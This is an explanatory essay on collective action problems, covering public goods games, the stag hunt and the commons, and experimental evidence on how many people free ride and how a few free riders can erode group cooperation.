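# Self-interest versus group welfare in collective action: opportunists, incentives, social motives, norms and policing

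## Why can self-interest harm a group, and which explanations compete?

In a collective action problem, every member of a group would be better off if all of them cooperated than if none did, but each member's self-interest favors not cooperating. Farmers who share an irrigation canal all gain when everybody helps to clear it, but each farmer gains a little more by staying at home while the others dig. Workers who want a union and fishing fleets that want fish next year face much the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes this from a coordination problem, in which people miss a shared benefit because they lack information, as when two friends wait for each other at different cathedrals.

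A free rider is a person who contributes nothing, whatever the others contribute. If everyone reasoned only from self-interest, one might expect everyone to free ride and the canal to silt up. This happens in some places, but in many others people come to clear the canal, and economists, psychologists, anthropologists and biologists disagree about why.

### A game with four players

Experimenters study the problem with the linear public goods game. Each player receives tokens and decides how many to keep and how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all the players, including those who put nothing in. The marginal per capita return is the amount each player gets back from one token in the pot, and it equals the multiplier divided by the number of players (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025, *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment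 Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*). The game is a social dilemma when this return is below 1, so that each contributed token returns less than one token to its contributor, but above 1/n, where n is the number of players, so that it returns more than one token to the group as a whole.

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, gave students in Zurich a version with four players, 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4 per token. If player *i* contributes $g_i$ tokens, that player earns

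$$\pi_i = 20 - g_i + 0.4\,(g_1 + g_2 + g_3 + g_4).$$

The first part, $20 - g_i$, is what the player kept, and the rest is the player's share of the pot. If all four contribute everything, the pot holds 80 tokens and each player earns 0.4 × 80 = 32. If nobody contributes, each earns 20. If three contribute everything and the fourth keeps everything, the pot holds 60 and each player's share is 24. The three contributors earn only that share, while the free rider also keeps the original 20 and earns 44.

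| Other players who contribute all 20 | Earnings from contributing 20 | Earnings from keeping 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 20 |
| 1 | 16 | 28 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 |
| 3 | 32 | 44 |

In every row, a player earns 12 more tokens by keeping all 20 than by contributing them, because each contributed token returns only 0.4 to the contributor, a loss of 0.6. Keeping everything is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the others do. It is also what every player does in the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing their own choice alone. A player who contributes everything while the others keep theirs ends with 8 tokens instead of 20. Full cooperation is unstable because a player who stops contributing gets 44 tokens instead of 32, while each of the other three loses 8. This structure is called a prisoner's dilemma. The textbook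 CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* gives an example with the same structure, in which farmers decide whether to contribute to an irrigation project and each earns 22 dollars if all contribute and nothing if none does.

Playing the game ten times does not change the conclusion if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody has a reason to contribute in round ten, so contributing in round nine cannot earn a reward, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. In *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (2000) explains that this argument assumes that players are fully rational, understand the game, care only about their own money and believe the others are rational too, and that no outsider can enforce an agreement between them.

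### The stag hunt and the commons

Some group problems look like this one but have a different structure. In the stag hunt, which comes from a story by Rousseau, two hunters can each catch a hare alone or catch a stag together. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, values the hare at 3 whatever the other hunter does, the shared stag at 4 for each hunter, and a lone attempt at the stag at 0. Each hunter does best by contributing to the stag hunt if the other does, so neither is tempted to betray a willing partner. But both hunting hare is also an equilibrium, and doubt alone can keep them there. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either animal expects 2 from hunting stag, and so hunts hare. With these payoffs, hunting stag is better only if the hunter is more than 75 per cent sure that the other will do the same.

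Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which cooperating is the best choice only if the other player cooperates too. Skyrms shows this with a two-person prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the victim 1. After each round there is a 0.6 chance of another. One strategy is to always defect. Another, called a trigger strategy, is to cooperate until the partner defects and never again afterwards. Two trigger players get a total of 7.5 each on average, while a constant defector who meets a trigger player gets 7, so a selfish player does better by cooperating with a trigger player. Against a constant defector, the trigger strategy gets 4 and defection 5, so the choice to cooperate depends on trusting the other player. Repetition also makes motives harder to read, because a wholly selfish person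 may cooperate for years in a lasting relationship, just as a kind person would.

Taylor (1987), in *Introduction to ‘The Possibility of Cooperation’*, argues that important classes of public goods problem are not prisoner's dilemmas. Some are stag hunts, which Taylor calls assurance games. More are games of chicken, in which each party would rather do the job alone than see it left undone, but would much prefer that someone else do it. The linear game is therefore a hard case for cooperation, which is part of its appeal to experimenters and a reason for caution in applying its results to other situations.

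Another distinction is between public goods and common-pool resources, though self-interest can leave everyone worse off with either. A public good, such as street lighting, is available to everyone, and one person's use leaves as much for the rest. It is also hard to keep people from using a common-pool resource, such as a fish stock, but what one person takes is no longer there for others, so people contribute by limiting what they take. In the biologist Garrett Hardin's "tragedy of the commons", which Taylor retells, a herder who adds an animal to a full pasture gets all of its milk and meat but bears only a share of the harm from overgrazing, so every herder keeps adding animals. Taylor doubts that Europe's old grazing commons were open to everyone. Whaling is a better example. In the 1950s and 1960s, whalers knowingly took blue and fin whales far faster than the animals could breed,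 and the International Whaling Commission had no power to enforce a limit.

### Olson's argument and the laboratory

Until the 1960s, many social scientists assumed that a group with a common interest would act on it, much as a person would. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued instead that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not act for their common interest unless somebody coerces them or offers each of them a separate incentive to contribute, even if they all agree about the goal and how to reach it. Russell Hardin, who wrote an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, described the older view as a fallacy of composition because it treats what is good for the group as if it were a reason for each member to contribute.

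Group size matters because each member gets back a smaller share of their own contribution as the group grows. If the four-player game had 80 players and the pot were still multiplied by 1.6, the return per token would drop from 0.4 to 0.02. David Hume partly anticipated this in 1739–40, when he wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand hardly could. Olson made an exception for small groups, where he expected some voluntary effort, though usually less than would be best for the members. He allowed that a group of altruists might serve its common interest, but he thought this possibility "usually of no practical importance".

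Marwell and Ames (1981), in *Economists Free Ride, Does Anyone Else?*, tested that last judgement. They separated a weak claim, that voluntary groups provide less than the best amount of a public good, from a strong one, that they provide practically none. In their basic experiment, they gave 32 high-school students in Madison, Wisconsin, 225 tokens each and told them they belonged to a group of 80. A token kept was worth one cent. A token invested in the group earned the group about 2.2 cents, of which the investor received less than 0.03 of a cent. Five of the six experts who told Marwell and Ames what theory predicted put investment below 5 per cent. The students invested 42 per cent. When the stakes were five times higher, investment fell to between 28 and 35 per cent, though differences between interviewers made that result harder to interpret. These results are consistent with the weak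 claim but contradict the strong one, and the high-stakes figures suggest that people give some weight to the cost of being generous.

By 2000 researchers had run so many public goods experiments that Ostrom could list seven findings that any theory has to explain:

1. In a single game, or in the first round of several, people contribute 40 to 60 per cent of their tokens.
2. Contributions then decline but stay well above zero, until an announced last round in which over 70 per cent of people typically give nothing.
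3. People who expect others to cooperate are more likely to cooperate themselves.
4. Experience does not simply teach people to free ride. When experienced players knew that they had 40 or 60 rounds ahead of them, contributions fell more slowly than in games of 10 rounds.
5. Face-to-face talk raises cooperation a great deal, and the effect lasts through the final round. Promises typed into a computer do much less.
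6. People spend their own money to punish those who contribute less than average, even in the last round.
7. The framing of the game and its rules change how much people give.

The decline fits the selfish model best, and the effect of talk probably fits it worst. Ostrom reports that people use the time to work out the best joint plan, extract promises from each other and scold the group when contributions fall short. Nobody enforces the promises, so a selfish player would make them and break them. The third finding also fits poorly, because beliefs about other people should make no difference to a player who has a dominant strategy.

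Some players may contribute because they misunderstand their own interests, which Russell Hardin lists among the possible explanations of collective action, but this is unlikely to account for most contributions. When Marwell and Ames brought back 32 people who had already taken part and doubled the payoffs, these players invested 47 per cent. In Zurich, all 44 students answered ten control questions correctly before they played.

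Average contributions do not always fall between 40 and 60 per cent, however. The Zurich students, playing once and anonymously, gave an average of 6.7 of their 20 tokens, or about a third. Alsobay and colleagues found higher contributions when they ran 360 versions of the game with 7,100 people. In the first wave, contributions averaged 73 per cent without punishment and 80 per cent with it. Many of the 360 versions had a chat window, and in some the tokens started in the pot and players had to withdraw them. Ostrom explains the general pattern by suggesting that populations mix several types of player, some selfish and some willing to cooperate if others do.

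### Four accounts

One account of these facts blames a minority of opportunists, people who harm the group whenever they gain by it and who may cooperate when they gain by that instead. Hume called such a person a "sensible knave", someone who is usually honest but watches for advantageous exceptions. On this account, everyone else would contribute gladly, but nobody likes others living off their work, so more people follow the knaves' example.

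A second account, which follows Hobbes and Olson, is that people defect because of the incentives they face, not because they are unusual. The payoffs reward withholding, so most people who face them will eventually withhold.

A third explanation is that most people have innate social motives. They like to share and return favours, and they resent cheats, so tokens are only part of what they want from the game. A fourth is that people follow social norms, which are rules they prefer to follow if they expect enough others to follow them and to think people should. Ostrom connects these two explanations by suggesting that people inherit a propensity to learn norms, much as they inherit one for learning grammar, but that the norms they learn differ between cultures.

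In their pure forms the accounts make different predictions.

| Account | If the opportunists leave | If sanctions end | If people act anonymously |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic minority | Cooperation rises and stays high | Opportunists defect, and others follow once they notice | Opportunists defect, while most others carry on for a time |
| Misaligned incentives | Little changes, because other members take the same opportunity | Contributions fall throughout the group, unless something else rewards them | Contributions fall, because a good reputation no longer pays |
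| Innate social motives | Cooperation rises somewhat, because fewer people provoke others into withholding | Much cooperation survives, and some people punish cheats at their own expense | Much cooperation survives, even among strangers who meet once |
| Social norms | The effect depends on whether expectations change | Cooperation lasts while people expect others to keep the rule | People who would feel guilty keep the rule, and people who fear only disapproval may drop it |

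The opportunist and incentive accounts differ most clearly on what happens when the opportunists leave. This is also the hardest difference to test, because nobody can identify the opportunists with confidence. In models summarised by the University of Cambridge, Jonathan Goodman found that many individuals may cooperate only because they have no opportunity to do otherwise. Expelling everyone who has cheated would leave those people in the group. If cheating then resumed, it would be hard to tell whether the incentives had corrupted honest members or given hidden opportunists a chance to cheat.

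Anonymity is a better test of social motives, though it cannot easily separate them from internalized norms. Ostrom distinguishes guilt, which a person feels without any audience, from shame, which depends on others knowing. This distinction explains the split prediction in the table's last row. Taylor doubts that norms explain much by themselves. He argues that if people follow a norm because they want to, there was no collective action problem to solve. If they follow it because others punish violations, the punishment explains their behaviour, and somebody has to provide it. This objection is strong against norms that rest wholly on penalties. It seems weaker where a person's willingness to contribute depends on what others do and expect, since a change in expectations can then change behaviour even if payoffs and penalties stay the same.

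More than one explanation can apply to the same case. A few opportunists may start a decline that ordinary incentives then sustain, and an inherited dislike of cheats may give a local norm its force. How much each contributes varies, and this affects what policing (watching for defection and penalising it) has to do. If a small minority causes the trouble, the police need only find those few and deter or exclude them. If the incentives cause it, policing has to change them for everybody. In the four-player game, for example, a player who keeps all 20 tokens must expect to lose more than 12 of them. Where most people have social motives, policing mainly reassures willing contributors that others will not exploit them. Where cooperation rests on a norm, penalties help by showing people that others still take the rule seriously, so who sees a penalty may matter as much as its size.

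## How many people exploit a group when they can?

Economics has a well-known version of the minority account. Williamson (1993), in *Opportunism and its Critics*, argued that firms write long contracts and appoint managers, instead of relying on people's promises, because of opportunism, or "self-interest seeking with guile". An opportunist may lie, cheat or steal, but may also keep to the letter of an agreement while violating its spirit. Williamson thought that most people, most of the time, go about their business with hardly a thought of opportunism, partly because they are well socialised and partly because contracts and rules leave them little to gain from it. In his view, contracts still need safeguards because a "determined minority" would otherwise exploit everyone else.

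Even a small minority of opportunists does harm if nobody can tell who they are. Suppose a supplier has to buy a special machine to fill one customer's order. A dishonest customer could wait until the supplier has bought it and then demand a lower price. A supplier who cannot tell honest customers from dishonest ones will charge all of them more to cover the risk, unless they offer a safeguard such as a deposit. Honest customers therefore have reason to want safeguards too. Williamson quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who held that societies need sanctions "not as the normal motive for obedience, but as a guarantee" that people who obey willingly will not lose out to those who do not.

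An earlier remark by Williamson makes the minority harder to define. Hodgson (2004), in *Opportunism is not the only reason why firms exist*, quotes him as writing in 1979 that people need not all be equally opportunistic; it is enough that the less opportunistic are hard to identify in advance and that, even among them, "most have their price". But if most people will act opportunistically for a large enough gain, opportunists are not a separate kind of person, and a bigger temptation will produce more of them. This is close to the incentive account, and it means that any estimate of how many people exploit a group has to specify how much they would gain by it.

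Counting broken agreements would not show how many people are opportunists either. Hodgson accepts that opportunism exists, but points out that people also let each other down because they misunderstand an instruction, carry it out badly or object to it on moral grounds. He gives the example of a British assistant at an American company whose boss told her to "post" a document. She mailed it, but the boss had wanted it on the notice board. An employer who looked only at the result might have thought she had ignored the instruction.

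Some management scholars raise a different objection: managers who treat people as opportunists may turn them into opportunists. If a firm watches all its staff closely because a few might cheat, the others may resent it and stop doing anything that nobody checks. The managers then see more shirking, conclude that they were right and tighten the controls. Where this happens, the amount of cheating in a closely watched workplace is a poor measure of how many people would have cheated if they weren't watched.

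### Sorting people into types

Laboratory games avoid some of these problems because everyone faces the same written rules and nobody has a manager. Ostrom proposed that populations mix at least three types of people. Rational egoists care only about their own payoff. Conditional cooperators contribute more when others do, or when they expect others to. Willing punishers will scold free riders or pay to penalise them if they get the chance. Some conditional cooperators also punish. Conditional cooperators differ in patience too, and some cut their contributions as soon as others disappoint them.

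It is hard to count egoists just by watching people play. Somebody who contributes early in a repeated game might be a cooperator or an egoist who wants to keep the others contributing. Somebody who contributes nothing might be an egoist, or a conditional cooperator who expects the worst of other people. Fischbacher and colleagues dealt with both problems by asking each player for a complete plan instead of a single choice, a technique that economists call the strategy method. They used the four-player game with 20 tokens and a return of 0.4, which ran as follows:

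1. Each player decides how many tokens to contribute without knowing what the others will do. This is the player's unconditional contribution.
2. Each player then fills in a table with 21 rows, one for every average amount, from 0 to 20 tokens, that the other three might contribute. In each row the player writes what he or she would contribute in that case.
3. One participant throws a four-sided die, which picks one member of each group. For that person the table counts, and for the other three the unconditional contribution counts.
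4. The computer averages the three unconditional contributions, rounds the result, finds that row in the fourth player's table and pays everyone accordingly.

For example, if three players contribute 4, 6 and 8 tokens, their average is 6. If the fourth player wrote 5 in the row for an average of 6, they contribute 5 tokens, so the pot holds 23 and each player gets 9.2 from it.

Players have a reason to fill in the table truthfully because any row may be the one that counts. A selfish player who enters 5 tokens in a row of the table loses 3 if that row comes up. A player who wants to match the others does best by entering matching amounts. Players cannot use the table to influence the other three, who do not see it before they choose. The students played only once, so they could not build a reputation. The table also separates willingness to contribute from expectations about others, because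 a pessimist who would match a generous group can say so in the rows for generous groups.

Of the 44 students in Zurich, 22 were conditional cooperators and 13 were free riders, who wrote zero in all 21 rows. Another six had tables that Fischbacher and colleagues call hump-shaped. These students roughly matched the others' average contribution up to about 10 tokens, then gave less as the others gave more. The remaining three fitted none of these patterns. The students gave almost the same answers when they filled in a hypothetical table after the experiment.

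These categories are not clear-cut. Only four of the conditional cooperators matched the others exactly, and 12 per cent of the entries in the conditional cooperators' tables were higher than the average contribution of the other players. Most of them wanted to contribute a little less than everyone else, which is a mild way of exploiting a group. The free riders were not entirely consistent either, and gave an average of 2 tokens when they chose unconditionally. The amounts varied widely, so a few students probably gave most of these tokens. Perhaps some of them hoped that a conditional cooperator would respond by giving more, but the response was unlikely to cover their loss. Giving three extra tokens costs the giver 1.8 and raises the average by one, and a fourth player who matches that increase returns only 0.4 to the giver.

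A group of 44 students is too small to settle what share of people free ride. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations. Researchers had defined the types differently, so Thöni and Volk first refined the definitions and applied them to everybody. Conditional cooperation was again the most common pattern, at about 62 per cent, and free riding was frequent. Very few people contributed a fixed amount above the minimum whatever the others did. Free riders were a minority, since they and all the remaining types together made up about 38 per cent. In another experiment, Fischbacher and Gächter put free riders at 23 per cent.

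The definition of a type still matters, even with thousands of tables. Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022) report a different grouping, in which 38.8 per cent of people are strong conditional cooperators, who match the others exactly or almost exactly. In Zurich only 9 per cent of the students matched exactly. Much of the difference is probably due to the inclusion of people who match almost exactly.

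### Do people keep their type?

If opportunists are a distinct minority, the same people should free ride next month and in other games. Gächter, Lee and Sefton (2022) review earlier research on this in *The Variability of Conditional Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, and the results are mixed. Volk, Thöni and Ruigrok had the same people describe their strategies three times over five months. Half kept the same strategy throughout, and 71 per cent of them were conditional cooperators, so at most about 15 per cent of the whole sample were free riders on all three occasions. When Muller and colleagues repeated a public goods game five times, only 37 per cent of players never changed their strategy, although earlier choices helped to predict later ones. Two other research groups found that conditional cooperation became less common with repetition.

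Types carry over somewhat better from one game to another. In two studies, people who cooperated conditionally in a prisoner's dilemma also tended to do so in a public goods game. But neither finding shows how people respond as the temptation grows, so neither tests the claim that most people would exploit a group if the temptation were large enough.

Gächter and colleagues tested this with a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other responds. They recruited Americans online, and 106 of them completed eight versions with different payoffs. In each version, players chose how they would respond if the first player cooperated and if the first player defected. They did not learn what their partner had done until the end, when the computer picked one version to pay out.

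In one version, two players who cooperated would earn 5 dollars each. If the first player cooperated and the second defected, the second would earn 6 dollars and the first 1.80. In this version, 44 per cent of people were conditional cooperators. Raising the defector's earnings to 8 dollars, with everything else the same, reduced that share to 27 per cent.

Over the eight versions, 13 per cent of people always defected and 13 per cent always cooperated conditionally. The other 74 per cent changed their strategy at least once. On average, they cooperated conditionally in three versions and free rode in three.

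Switching does not mean that people have no stable motives. In a model by the economists Fehr and Schmidt, some people dislike earning more than others, and the parameter β measures how much. Each dollar by which they are ahead costs them as much satisfaction as losing β dollars. Let R be what each player gets if both cooperate, T what a lone defector gets and S what the victim gets. A second player who returns cooperation gets R, and nobody is ahead. One who defects gets T but also feels the inequality, so that defection is worth T − β(T − S). The second player therefore does best to cooperate if

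$$\beta \ge \frac{T-R}{T-S}.$$

This threshold is 1/4.2, or 0.24, in the version with a 6-dollar temptation and 3/6.2, or 0.48, in the version with an 8-dollar temptation. The same person, with a β of 0.3, would cooperate in the first version and defect in the second. The table gives the threshold and the share of people who cooperated conditionally for the four versions in which two defectors would earn 4 dollars each.

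| Victim's earnings | Defector's earnings | Lowest β at which a person cooperates | Conditional cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.40 | $6 | 0.18 | 48% |
| $1.80 | $6 | 0.24 | 44% |
| $0.40 | $8 | 0.39 | 35% |
| $1.80 | $8 | 0.48 | 27% |

Cooperation falls as the threshold rises, as the model predicts. People seem to care both about what they would gain by cheating and about how much it would hurt their partner. The model fits less well in the other four versions, where two defectors would earn only 2 dollars each. There the larger temptation reduced conditional cooperation by just 3 or 4 percentage points, which could be chance. The model cannot explain the smaller effect, because what two defectors earn is not part of the condition.

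Random error might also produce this pattern, since people may make fewer mistakes when mistakes cost them more. To separate the two explanations, Baader, Gächter and colleagues, in *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* (2022; journal version February 2026), had people play 64 games and estimated how erratic each person's choices were and how much weight the person put on other people's payoffs. Most people put a clearly positive weight on others' payoffs. Baader and colleagues conclude that conditional cooperation is "not a fixed trait" and depends on how a person's concern for others interacts with the incentives of the game.

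These results are evidence against the idea that a few selfish people live among a cooperative majority who would never behave like them. Most people care about others to some extent, but many will still exploit a partner if the gain is large enough. Williamson's remark about price fits the results better than his remark about a determined minority.

### Are conditional cooperators just confused?

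All these counts rest on the assumption that people understand the game. In 2016, Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West challenged this assumption by having people play with computers. A contribution cannot help a computer, so even a kind player who understands the rules should contribute nothing. Yet the proportions of conditional cooperators, free riders and others were much the same as in earlier experiments where people played with humans.

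That comparison used a small sample and different people in the two situations. A larger experiment, reported in *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022), removed both weaknesses. Researchers at the University of Lausanne had 845 people fill in the contribution table twice, once for a group with three other humans and once for a group with three computers. They told participants that the computers would contribute random amounts and that nobody else's earnings were at stake. Participants had to click a button confirming that they were in a group with the computer only before they could continue.

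With human partners, 76 per cent of people cooperated conditionally and 10 per cent free rode, compared with 69 per cent and 17 per cent with computers. People gave computers 89 per cent as much as they gave humans. Only 7 per cent cooperated conditionally with humans and gave computers nothing, as one would expect of somebody who understands the game and wants to be fair.

The researchers also checked whether the empty boxes in the table prompted people to write something in them. For 64 participants, they filled every box with a zero beforehand, so that contributing took extra effort. Even then, 70 per cent changed some of the zeros and gave money to computers. For another 64, they filled every box with 20, and only one of these people gave the computers nothing.

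One explanation is that people mistake the public goods game for something like a stag hunt, in which people earn the most by contributing if the others do. A selfish person who made this mistake would fill in the table the same way as a conditional cooperator. The true share of selfish people may therefore be higher than the share of people who enter only zeros.

Another explanation is that people who are used to returning favours may do so out of habit, even when their partner is a machine. In one earlier study, participants who agreed that they had treated computers as if they were human also gave the computers more. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* accepts this possibility but argues that the habit could also be misapplied to anonymous strangers, in which case the table would still not measure what people want. This is a good reply if the aim is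 to measure preferences, but it matters less for counting the people who exploit a group, because a farmer who helps to clear the canal out of habit is not exploiting the neighbours.

Confusion is a bigger problem, since people may stop contributing once they see how to earn more. In *Economic games don't show altruism*, an interview with Narain, Burton-Chellew described an analysis of 236 players. Their choices fitted a rule of learning to earn more money better than rules based on helping the group or copying its members. He cautioned that such results mean these experiments cannot show that people are altruistic, but do not necessarily mean that people are selfish.

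Wang and colleagues (2024) disputed the role of confusion, concluding that it cannot explain cooperation. In their two experiments, people had to answer every question in a quiz about the game's incentives correctly before they could play. By their measure, 2.5 per cent of people in the first experiment and 4 per cent in the second then misunderstood the game. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) replied in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* that 74 per cent of the people in the second experiment had failed a different question, the one that Burton-Chellew and colleagues used.

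Two studies asked people how a player who wants to earn as much as possible should act. Wang and colleagues told people that the rest of the group had contributed 30 units and asked how much they should contribute, to which the correct answer is nothing. Burton-Chellew and colleagues asked whether the amount a player should contribute in a single round depends on what the others contribute, and the correct answer is no. Strømland and colleagues argue that anybody who understands the game should get both right, but that the question about the 30 units misses one kind of mistake. Some people may wrongly think that their contribution can influence what others do in the same round, but this belief would not affect their answer when the question has already fixed what the others contributed.

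The true figure is probably between 4 and 74 per cent. A person can work out one example correctly straight after a quiz without understanding the general rule, but the more abstract question is easy to misread, and some people may have answered it as a question about fairness. Fosgaard and colleagues, cited by Strømland and colleagues, provide better evidence. They asked a question similar to that of Wang and colleagues to 2,042 people who had already passed a quiz, and about 40 per cent got it wrong. These people also divided into types quite differently from the rest. Wang and colleagues had found no significant link between confusion and type, but their sample was only 72 people.

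Confusion is probably a smaller problem in the two-player game of Gächter and colleagues, where people answered eight questions about the payoffs before each version. One of the four available plans, to defect against people who cooperate and cooperate with people who defect, makes almost no sense, so its frequency gives a rough check on random choices. About 5 per cent of the plans were of this kind. If people who choose at random pick each of the four plans equally often, about 20 per cent of all plans were random, and these would account for only 5 of the 38 percentage points of conditional cooperation. This calculation would not detect a systematic misunderstanding, but it is harder to see what people would misunderstand when both players' earnings are on the screen.

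### How large is the minority?

The answer depends heavily on what one counts, even within a single experiment.

| What the researchers counted | Sample | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gives nothing in any row of the table (Zurich) | 44 | 30% |
| Gives humans nothing in any row of the table (Lausanne) | 845 | 10% |
| Gives nothing to humans or to computers (Lausanne) | 845 | 9% |
| Gives humans nothing, among people who gave computers nothing (Lausanne) | 140 | 52% |
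| Plans to defect whatever the partner does, average of eight versions | 106 | 45% |
| Plans to defect whatever the partner does, in all eight versions | 106 | 13% |

The 52 per cent comes from the people in Lausanne who most clearly understood the game. Of the 140 who gave computers nothing, 73 also gave humans nothing, while 61 cooperated with humans conditionally. About half of the population would be free riders if everyone in the sample were like these 140, but they may well be unusual. People who calculate their earnings carefully may also be more selfish than average, and anybody who returns favours out of habit would probably have given the computers something and so been excluded.

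A reasonable estimate is that 10 to 15 per cent of people will exploit a group in nearly every anonymous experimental game. They are the closest thing in the data to a fixed minority of opportunists, though the experiments may have missed some others who were confused about the game. Far more people will exploit somebody in at least some circumstances. In the most tempting of the eight prisoner's dilemmas, 27 per cent cooperated conditionally. If another 12 per cent, the average across the versions, cooperated unconditionally, then about 60 per cent were ready to exploit a partner who had just trusted them.

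Most of these experiments involved a few dollars, and nobody knows how much the figures would change if the stakes were much higher. Ostrom believed that larger payoffs do not change the broad pattern. She cites an experiment by Cameron in Indonesia in which one person offered another a share of a sum worth three months' wages, and the other could reject the offer and leave both with nothing. More than half of those making offers offered between 40 and 50 per cent. But a selfish person might have done the same for fear of rejection, so this does not show that people would be equally generous when they can exploit others safely. The games also gave people little chance to lie, which is a large part of what Williamson meant by opportunism. Some people who withhold a few tokens from strangers might never deceive a colleague, or might do so only for more money than a laboratory can offer.

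Testing people in advance would therefore be an unreliable way to keep opportunists out of a group. Some people who passed would still exploit the group for a larger gain than the test offered, and many who failed would have cooperated at other payoffs.

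## Can a few free riders end everyone else's cooperation?

Even if only 10 to 15 per cent of people free ride almost every time, they could do damage far out of proportion to their number. The group first loses the free rider's own contribution, then loses more as other members notice and cut theirs.

Suppose one player in the four-player game never contributes, and the other three each give what the rest of their group gave on average in the previous round. These three start by giving 15 tokens each. Each of them sees two people who gave 15 and one who gave nothing, an average of 10, so all three give 10 in the second round. Each then sees an average of 6.7 and gives that. Contributions shrink by a third every round, although three of the four players are only trying to match the others.

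Contributions also fall without a free rider if all four players give 80 per cent of what the others gave in the previous round. In that case they fall by a fifth every round. The table shows what each player other than the free rider gives.

| Group | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One free rider, three who match exactly | 15 | 10 | 6.7 | 4.4 | 0.4 |
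| No free rider, four who match 80 per cent | 15 | 12 | 9.6 | 7.7 | 2.0 |
| One free rider, three who match 80 per cent | 15 | 8 | 4.3 | 2.3 | 0.1 |

One free rider is therefore enough to cause a decline, but a group can also decline without one. Four players who matched each other exactly would stay at 15 tokens indefinitely.

### Decline without free riders

Real players are closer to the 80 per cent group than to the exact matchers. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) ran two linked experiments with 140 students in Zurich. In one, each student filled in a contribution table. Based on these tables, 55 per cent were conditional cooperators, 23 per cent were free riders, 12 per cent had hump-shaped tables and 10 per cent fit none of these types. In the other, the students played ten rounds of the four-player game, and the computer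 reshuffled the groups every round so students had little reason to build a reputation. Each round, they also guessed the average contribution of the other three and earned a little extra for a good guess. Fischbacher and Gächter could then compare what each student gave with the table entry for that student's guess.

Contributions started at about 8 tokens and fell in all six sessions. The students' expectations fell too, but with a delay. On average, they followed this rule:

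$$\text{new belief} = 0.57 \times \text{old belief} + 0.42 \times \text{what the others just gave} + 0.12.$$

A student who expected 10 tokens and saw 4 would expect about 7.5 next time. Because expectations adjusted only partway, contributions fell more slowly than in the table above, where players respond fully to the last round. The students also gave more than their own tables predicted, especially in the first five rounds. Fischbacher and Gächter suggest that some students may have been trying to encourage the others.

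To find out what caused the decline, they simulated the ten rounds under different assumptions. When simulated players updated their beliefs as the students had, but gave exactly what they expected others to give, contributions hardly fell. Growing pessimism alone therefore did not explain the decline. When the players used the students' real tables, the simulation followed the real contributions closely. In a third version, every player used the same average table, giving about 1 token plus 0.425 of what the others gave. Contributions fell almost as fast even though no player was a free rider. They levelled off only near the end, when the students' contributions kept falling.

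The third simulation still includes the free riders' zeros in the average table, but removing them would not change the conclusion. If 23 per cent of the tables contain only zeros, the rest average about 1.2 tokens plus 0.55 times what the others give. People who follow that rule give less than the others whenever the others give more than about 2.8 tokens, so contributions that start at 8 would still fall. Fischbacher and Gächter conclude that free riders only speed up a decline that would happen anyway.

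### Changing who is in the group

Because the groups changed every round, the Zurich experiment could not show how a free rider affects a group that stays together. De Oliveira, Croson and Eckel (2014) tested this in *One bad apple?* by identifying people's types in advance, then forming groups of three from only selfish people and conditional cooperators. Groups with more selfish members earned less, partly because those members gave little and partly because the conditional cooperators gave less when grouped with them. The second effect grew with the number of selfish members. A 2009 draft of the study also reported that contributions fell in groups made up entirely of conditional cooperators. People reacted more strongly when others gave less than they expected than when others gave more, so ordinary variation in giving was enough to lower a group's contributions.

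Keeping cooperators together seems to help, though. Gächter and Thöni (2005) ranked people by how much they had contributed, grouped those with similar contributions and told them so. The groups of cooperators kept their contributions higher than even the most cooperative randomly formed groups. De Oliveira and colleagues point out that this design both gave people more cooperative partners and told them about it. In their own experiment, they told only half the groups what types of people were in them, and the published results were similar either way. This suggests that partners' behaviour matters more than knowing their type.

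A person who always contributes should have the opposite effect to a free rider. If one player always gives 20 tokens and the other three give 80 per cent of the average they see, the three players' contributions fall from 15 tokens to about 11.4 and stay there. Weber and Murnighan (2008), in *Suckers or Saviors?*, tested the idea with groups of four who played 20 rounds. In each round, players either kept 60 units or gave them up so that every member received 40. In some groups, one member secretly worked for the experimenters and always contributed. In the first of two randomised experiments, the other members of these groups contributed in 9.5 of the last 16 rounds, compared with 7 in groups without a consistent contributor. In the second, they contributed in 12.3 rounds if the consistent contributor was supposedly a PhD student and 9.7 if she was supposedly a part-time secretary. Members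 of groups without one contributed in 4 rounds.

These comparisons probably exaggerate the effect. Weber and Murnighan excluded the control groups in which a real participant happened to contribute in every round, or nearly every round, and those groups were unusually cooperative. With those groups included and all real participants counted, the published figures imply control averages of roughly 8.3 and 8.9 rounds, against 9.5 and 11.1 in the groups with a planted contributor. One reliable contributor probably helps, but by much less than the published gaps suggest. Someone who always contributes also can never earn more than the other members of the same group.

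### Thresholds

People often face an all-or-nothing choice, such as whether to turn up to clear the canal, and then a tiny difference between two groups can decide whether cooperation survives. The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained why in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) by imagining a crowd of 100 people, each of whom will riot once a certain number of others have started. One person needs nobody else, the next needs one other rioter, the next needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second follows, and soon everyone is rioting. If the person who needs one other rioter is replaced by somebody who needs two, the riot ends with a single rioter, though the two crowds are almost identical.

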